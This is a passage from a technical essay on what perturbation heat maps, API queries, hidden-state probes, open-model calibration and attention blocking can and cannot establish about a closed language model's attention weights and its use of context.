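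The theorem requires the network to be analytic, which roughly means that it is so smooth that its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Softmax attention is analytic, but ReLU is not. Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of probes can identify every ReLU network, because a network can have a narrow bump between two neighbouring probes and output zero everywhere else.

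For a stack of 32 attention layers with $d = 4096$, $2q + 1$ is about 4.3 billion if we count every entry of the usual four matrices per layer. The outputs from all these probes would determine the network's function, meaning its output for every input, but the function does not always determine the attention weights. For example, if a head in the first layer writes in a direction that the second layer ignores, we can change where it attends without changing the function. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to find parameters that produce the function.

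To determine what each layer does, Sarangi and colleagues record the output of every layer as well as the final output. The learner then knows both what goes into a layer and what comes out, so each layer becomes a one-layer problem. If no layer has more than $h$ heads, a suitable set of

$$d(2h + 1) + 1$$

probes determines the input-output behaviour of every layer, for almost all parameter settings. With 32 heads per layer, the same stack needs 266,241 probes. The uniqueness result of Kim and Kim then applies to each layer separately, so these probes also determine the attention patterns of all merged heads that affect the layer's output.

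The stack in this theorem has no feed-forward layers, normalisation or residual stream. A more basic problem for an API caller is getting access to the layer outputs. Anyone who can record them is probably running an open-weight model and could read its attention weights directly.

### Two systems with identical outputs

All these theorems assume that the system contains attention. Imagine a transformer and a state-space model with identical reply probabilities for every possible prompt. Any deletion, replacement or sampling experiment would give the same results on both systems, apart from chance, so any score computed from those results would also be the same. If a method gave the transformer an attention weight of 0.72 on some word, it would give the state-space model the same weight, although a state-space model has no attention weights.

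Such pairs are easy to build. A head with $W = 0$ attends equally to all tokens, so it outputs the average of their values. A program without attention can do the same by keeping a running sum of the values and dividing it by the number of tokens. For values of 3, 1 and 5, both output 3, and without the second token, both output 4. The method of Bhattamishra and colleagues, applied to the running-sum program, gives $W = 0$ and therefore an attention weight of one third on each token. Those weights correctly describe a head that would behave like the program, but the program itself has no attention weights.

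A table listing the reply probabilities for every prompt up to the maximum length would also give the same outputs as a full-sized model. The table would be far too large to build, but the argument only requires that it be possible in principle.

The thought experiment proves that outputs alone cannot establish a system's attention weights, however many queries a caller makes. Anyone who infers attention from queries must also rely on information about the system's design. The $2q + 1$ probes of Sarangi and colleagues require this information too, because they distinguish only between networks of the same design.

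The thought experiment does not prove that queries leave attention undetermined once the design is known. In the one-layer models above, queries determine the attention of every head that affects the output. The thought experiment also gives little indication of how likely such a pair is in practice. A transformer and a state-space model that two companies trained separately would almost certainly respond differently to some prompts, and those differences could be evidence about which system was which.

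It also does not cast doubt on perturbation scores as measures of influence, because deleting the second token raises the output from 3 to 4 in both the head and the running-sum program.

A caller who trusts a provider's statement that its model is a standard transformer can rule out the state-space model. The caller still couldn't recover the attention weights, because none of the three papers shows how to do so from the final outputs of a many-layer transformer.

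## Which claims can be validated without the weights

Callers cannot recover a closed model's attention weights, but they can test some of the other conclusions that people draw from heat maps. Suppose someone gives a model several pages about a harbour and asks when the ferry leaves. The model answers "noon", and the timetable sentence has the highest perturbation score. A reader of the heat map might claim any of the following:

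- Dependence: a stated edit to the timetable sentence changes the answer.
- Source: the model took the answer from this sentence, not from what it had learned in training.
- Attention: particular heads, or attention weights averaged in a stated way, favour this sentence over the rest of the prompt.

A caller with only API access can test whether a model's output depends on a given part of the input. The caller can also test whether an answer came from the input, but only if the model could not have produced it from its training alone. A claim about attention requires either the weights or an assumption that the caller cannot check.

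### Testing dependence

A claim that the output depends on part of the input must specify the edit and the output measure. Testing it takes enough API calls, made in random order, to distinguish the effect from sampling noise. The linear datamodeling score, computed on sentence combinations that were not used to produce the heat map, is a further check.

Even perfect predictions would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured results contain noise. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the highest correlation to expect is

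$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.89 .$$

With 20 samples per prompt, the standard error can be as large as 0.16, which lowers this ceiling to 0.53. A correlation of 0.5 would then be close to the maximum.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, also test what happens when the model gets only the top-scoring passages. They measure its accuracy with the full context, with no context, with the top passages removed and with the top passages alone, and calculate two ratios:

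$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{top removed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}} .$$

These ratios separate the two ferry prompts that had identical Shapley values. Sentence A has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0 if either sentence alone is enough to produce the answer, and the two values swap if both sentences are needed. In one test by Trinh and colleagues on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the top three passages alone restored all the accuracy gained from the context. Removing those passages eliminated only 44% of that gain, so the remaining passages could replace much of what they contributed.

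### Placebos, other edits and other days

A placebo edit changes the wording of a passage but not its meaning, for example by replacing "leaves at noon" with "departs at noon". If rewording the passage shifts the answer as much as deleting it, the deletion score may reflect the model's sensitivity to wording. Suppose the caller makes 19 placebo edits and compares their effects with the deletion's. If the deletion were another placebo, it would have the largest of the 20 effects 5% of the time. Every edit needs the same number of samples, because a noisier score is more likely to be the largest.

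To control for the shift in position that a deletion causes, the caller can delete an irrelevant sentence of the same length from the same part of the prompt. Rewording does not control for this shift.

Neutral text is hard to identify in advance. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's replies and then answer again. In some runs, they made the model answer before it had written any new reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer, this early answer matched the later one 65% of the time, compared with 22% in a control condition where the copies did not see each other's replies.

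Batra and colleagues tested whether the amount of intervening text mattered by repeatedly inserting "Let me work through this carefully" before the early answer. The 43-percentage-point gap between the two conditions did not shrink. When they instead inserted the model's reasoning about a different question, the gap fell to under 5 points. Irrelevant text can therefore have a large effect of its own, so a caller should try more than one kind of placebo.

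Different types of edit also test different kinds of dependence. Deleting the timetable sentence tests whether the answer depends on its presence, while changing "noon" to "three o'clock" tests whether the answer changes with the stated time. An edit can also change only the passage's label. Batra and colleagues found that the same message had a different influence when the prompt attributed it to the model reading it instead of to another copy of the model. If only one type of edit has an effect, the claim should cover only that type.

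Finally, the caller should repeat the experiment on another day with fresh samples. If the effect disappears, either the first result was a false alarm or the provider changed the model. If it persists, the caller can claim that the output depends on the edited part of the input, but only for the model, edit and dates tested.

### Answers the model already knows

A passage can support an answer that the model would have given without it. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a document correctly states that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. A model that learned this in training will answer correctly without the document, so the document's score will be close to zero. A high score is ambiguous too, because the passage may have supplied the answer or may have contained a name that helped the model recall the answer from training.

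The influence of a passage depends on how probable the answer was without it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this in twelve models by recording the probabilities of possible answers before showing any evidence. They describe the effect of evidence for one answer over another as

$$\text{log-odds after} = w \times \text{log-odds before} + e ,$$

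where $e$ is the push from the evidence. A reasoner who followed Bayes' rule would have $w = 1$, but in their arithmetic tests $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose $w = 0.4$ and a sentence pushes towards "noon" with $e = 2$. If the log-odds of "noon" are −6 without the sentence, adding it raises them to −0.4, and the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.40. If they are −1 without it, adding it raises them to 1.6, and the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.83. The sentence pushes equally hard in both cases, but the perturbation score, measured in log-odds, is 5.6 in the first and 2.6 in the second, because the second model already gave "noon" a higher probability.

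To test whether an answer came from a passage, a caller should first ask the question without the passage, in several phrasings. If the model never gives the answer without the passage but reliably gives it with the passage, and nothing else in the prompt contains it, the passage is probably the source. The caller can strengthen the case by changing the fact in the passage and checking that the answer changes with it.

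Planting a made-up fact in the prompt gives nearly conclusive evidence of whether the model used it. The caller invents a ferry, gives it a random four-digit booking code, puts one sentence about it in the context and asks for the code. The model cannot have learned this code in training and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, so a correct answer almost certainly comes from the prompt. Repeating the test with new codes at different places in the context shows how reliably the model uses such sentences.

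When a model could have produced an answer from either the passage or its training, planting a false fact does not settle which it used. Suppose the caller replaces the real departure time, noon, with a false one. If the model outputs the false time, it used the passage in that prompt. If it still outputs "noon", it may have detected the conflict and rejected the passage, so this result does not prove that the original answer came from training. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) similarly criticizes studies that rely on conflicting facts for mixing up where an answer comes from and how the model resolves a conflict.

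### The same passages before and after fine-tuning

Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could separate the two sources. They trained copies of three open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on cybersecurity documents. They then built contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context had three passages from the training documents and three from held-out documents, and GPT-4o joined the shuffled passages into one smooth text.

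They ran four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on each model before and after this training. Agreement between each method's two rankings of the passages was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means the ranking stayed the same. The measure gives the most weight to the top ranks, and two random orderings of six passages would agree at about 0.33 on average, so the lowest agreement was barely above chance.

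Trinh and colleagues also turned the scores into labels, using rules based on the idea that a relevant passage with a low score probably repeats information the model already has. The labels were right at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They treat the unstable rankings as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should get the same score whether or not the model has memorised it. That is too strict for a measure of dependence, because a model depends less on a passage it has memorised, and the passage's leave-one-out score should fall. The labelling result is more relevant, since it suggests that the scores cannot reveal the source of an answer. Some of the errors may come from the reference labels, though, which record the collection a passage came from and not whether the model used it. The held-back material could also have been in the models'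 original training data.

### Probes for the source of an answer

Researchers have done better with access to a model's hidden states, the residual-stream vectors at each layer. Brink and colleagues chose names from Wikipedia passages and asked each model for the name in three ways without showing the passage. If any attempt succeeded, they counted the name as known and deleted it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If all three failed, they left the name in, so the model had to read it.

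They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the hidden states as input, to tell recalled answers from read ones. The best probes reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and false negatives) of about 0.96 in all three models. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording of the passages explains only part of the probes' performance. On two other question sets, a simpler linear probe was right at least 92% of the time.

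The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72% when the answer appeared in an unrelated passage. For questions that the model could answer from either source, the probes labelled 87% of the answers as read from the context. Callers most want to resolve this case, but the 87% cannot be checked because nobody knows the true source of those answers.

An API caller can reproduce the three knowledge questions but not the probe. A probe trained on an open model wouldn't work on a closed one either, because each model needs a probe trained on its own hidden states.

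### Two heat maps that agree

If a second perturbation map, computed with another method, matches the first, it is more credible that the output depends on the tokens both maps score highly, because the claim no longer rests on one way of combining edits. The match is not evidence about attention, since both maps are computed from changes in the output. The two heads with identical deletion effects would produce identical leave-one-out maps, although they attend most to different tokens.

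Rezaee and colleagues measured how well two perturbation methods agreed with each other and with attention on a task where a model writes biographies from lists of facts. They checked how often one method's top sentence was among another's highest-scoring sentences. For leave-one-out and a linear surrogate, this happened in 63% or 76% of cases, depending on which method supplied the top sentence. When either was compared with the average attention in the last layer, it happened in only 32% to 43% of cases. Judging by the two perturbation methods alone would therefore have overestimated how well they matched that attention.

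Good results on the usual checks don't validate claims about attention either. Trinh and colleagues found that the top-$k$ drop and the linear datamodeling score ranked attribution methods similarly. They say this is because both measure how removing parts of the input changes the likelihood of the response.

### Calibration on open-weight models

Calibration at least brings real attention weights into the comparison. The caller measures how well perturbation scores predict attention in models that anyone can open, and assumes that the closed model is similar. The procedure has five steps:

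1. Choose one attention statistic in advance. An example is the attention that each sentence receives at the position that predicts the first token of the answer, averaged over all heads in the middle third of the layers and divided by the number of tokens in the sentence.
2. Run the same prompts, edits and sampling procedure on several open-weight models, using only the outputs that the closed API would return.
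3. Record the attention statistic in each model.
4. Fit a rule that predicts the statistic from the perturbation scores, using all the models but one.
5. Test the rule on the remaining model, and repeat until every model has been left out once.

A rule needs to be tested on models it was not fitted to, because the closed model will be one of them. Closely related models should be left out of the fit together, since a rule fitted to one Qwen model may work well on another and still fail on every other family.

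Suppose six unrelated models give correlations of 0.71, 0.64, 0.58, 0.35, 0.12 and −0.05 between predicted and actual attention, each based on several hundred sentences. The mean is 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.31. If such correlations are roughly normally distributed across models, a 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from 0.07 to 0.71, so the scores probably do predict attention to some extent on average. But the caller has one particular closed model. The 95% prediction interval for a single new model is

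$$0.39 \pm 2.57 \times 0.31 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{6}},$$

which runs from −0.46 to beyond 1, the highest possible correlation. The scores could match attention in the closed model very well, or not at all. The caller may report that the scores predicted this statistic well in three of six open models and hardly at all in two, but has no basis for a claim about the closed model.

If all six correlations were instead close to 0.7, the caller could say that the closed model probably shows a similar relationship, provided that it resembles the open ones. Even then, the scores would misorder about a quarter of sentence pairs by attention (assuming normal distributions), so the claim would apply to sentences in general, not to the timetable sentence in particular.

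There are good reasons to doubt the assumption of similarity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted that average attention predicts the effects of ablations well in some models and badly in others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of model families, found that early attention layers contribute more to recalling facts than feed-forward layers do in Qwen-based models, contrary to earlier findings in GPT models. A closed model may also be far larger than any model in the calibration set, or use a different architecture. Even if it responds to edits like one of the open models, its attention may be different.

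### Reading the weights and blocking attention

The provider, or an auditor with internal access, can settle a claim about attention by running the prompt and recording the attention weights. The run has to include the system prompt and any hidden reasoning, because each weight depends on all the text before it. The claim that the model attended most to the timetable sentence is true if the chosen statistic is higher for that sentence than for the others.

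The weights still do not show whether that attention affected the answer. Attention blocking tests this by changing the weights and measuring the effect on the answer. To stop one position from attending to another in a given head, the researcher sets the score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. That weight becomes zero and the others increase so that they still sum to one, as in the deletion formula for a single head. But the token stays in the prompt, the other tokens keep their positions, and other positions can still attend to it. The researcher can therefore test one route at a time, which no edit to the text can do.

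Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J complete with "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in all heads of 9 neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2, which has 48, and 5 at a time in GPT-J, which has 28. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in information from the other words before information from the subject. Deleting "Beats Music" through an API would show that the answer depends on the name, but not at which positions or layers the model attends to it.

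### Why blocking is the better test of attention's role

An attention weight doesn't measure what the head copies or what later layers do with it, as attention sinks show. The effect of blocking attention reflects both, because the rest of the model still runs and produces an output. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), this gap between observed patterns and their causes led researchers to intervene on heads instead of only looking at their weights.

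In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) used both approaches on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, with the question either before or after an image. They recorded how much the answer position attended to each part of the prompt, then blocked that attention in all 36 layers. They used different samples of questions for the recording and the blocking.

| Part of the prompt | Highest average attention in any layer | Change in accuracy when blocked |
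|---|---|---|
| Image, question first | 0.237 | −0.096 |
| Question, question last | 0.148 | −0.056 |
| Image, question last | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Question, question first | 0.068 | +0.004 |

The weights were informative here, since ranking by attention roughly matches ranking by effect. But nobody could have predicted from the weights alone that 0.148 would matter and 0.094 would not. Abhinandan and colleagues also point out that blocking cuts only the direct route from the question to the answer position. Information about the question can still reach the answer position through other tokens that attended to it, so a result near zero does not show that the model did not use the question.

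### Controls for blocking

Blocking attention to a passage can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the passage. If removing the passage lowers the answer's log-probability by 1 but blocking attention to it lowers the log-probability by 3, some of the larger drop probably comes from general damage. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore compares each blocked link with links of other kinds in the same layers. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked a random stretch of text of the same size, which changed accuracy by at most 0.008.

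*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) treats heads found by observation only as "correlational candidates". It tests them by blocking their links between an item and its associated cultural identity, and uses links to an unrelated identity as a control. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) uses a gentler method, shifting 16% to 24% of the attention instead of removing it, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

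The choice of examples and layers also affects the results. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), which traces how audio models pass information to the answer, mainly uses questions the model answers correctly without intervention, because blocking is unreliable otherwise. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that the effect depends on the prompt and on which layers the researcher blocks.

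In hybrid models, blocking attention to a passage can leave some of its influence in place. When Batra and colleagues blocked attention to the other copies' messages, nearly all of their influence disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. About a fifth remained in Qwen3.5-9B, where 24 of the 32 layers carry information along the text without attention weights. A perturbation score would include that fifth, which no attention weight could account for.

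### What an auditor would need

An auditor who receives only a file of recorded attention weights can check where the heads attended, but not whether that attention affected the output. Testing the effect requires permission to run a modified version of the model with that attention blocked. The auditor would also have to confirm that the test copy is the model customers use, for example by comparing log-probabilities on the same prompts. The provider would not have to publish the model, since one attention statistic and the change in log-probability after blocking would answer the caller's question. The caller would have to trust the auditor, but would no longer have to assume that the closed model resembles open ones.

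| Claim | Evidence needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on this passage under a stated edit. | An effect that exceeds sampling noise and placebo edits, predicts held-out edits and recurs on another day | API |
| The model took an answer it did not know from this passage. | No correct answer without the passage, and answers that follow planted facts | API |
| The model took an answer it also knew from this passage. | A probe that works on cases with a known source, though its verdict here remains an inference | Hidden states |
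| Stated heads, or a stated average, favour this passage. | The attention weights; calibration on open models supports only a guess | Internal access |
| Attention to this passage affects the output. | Attention blocking, with other links blocked as controls | Permission to modify the running model |
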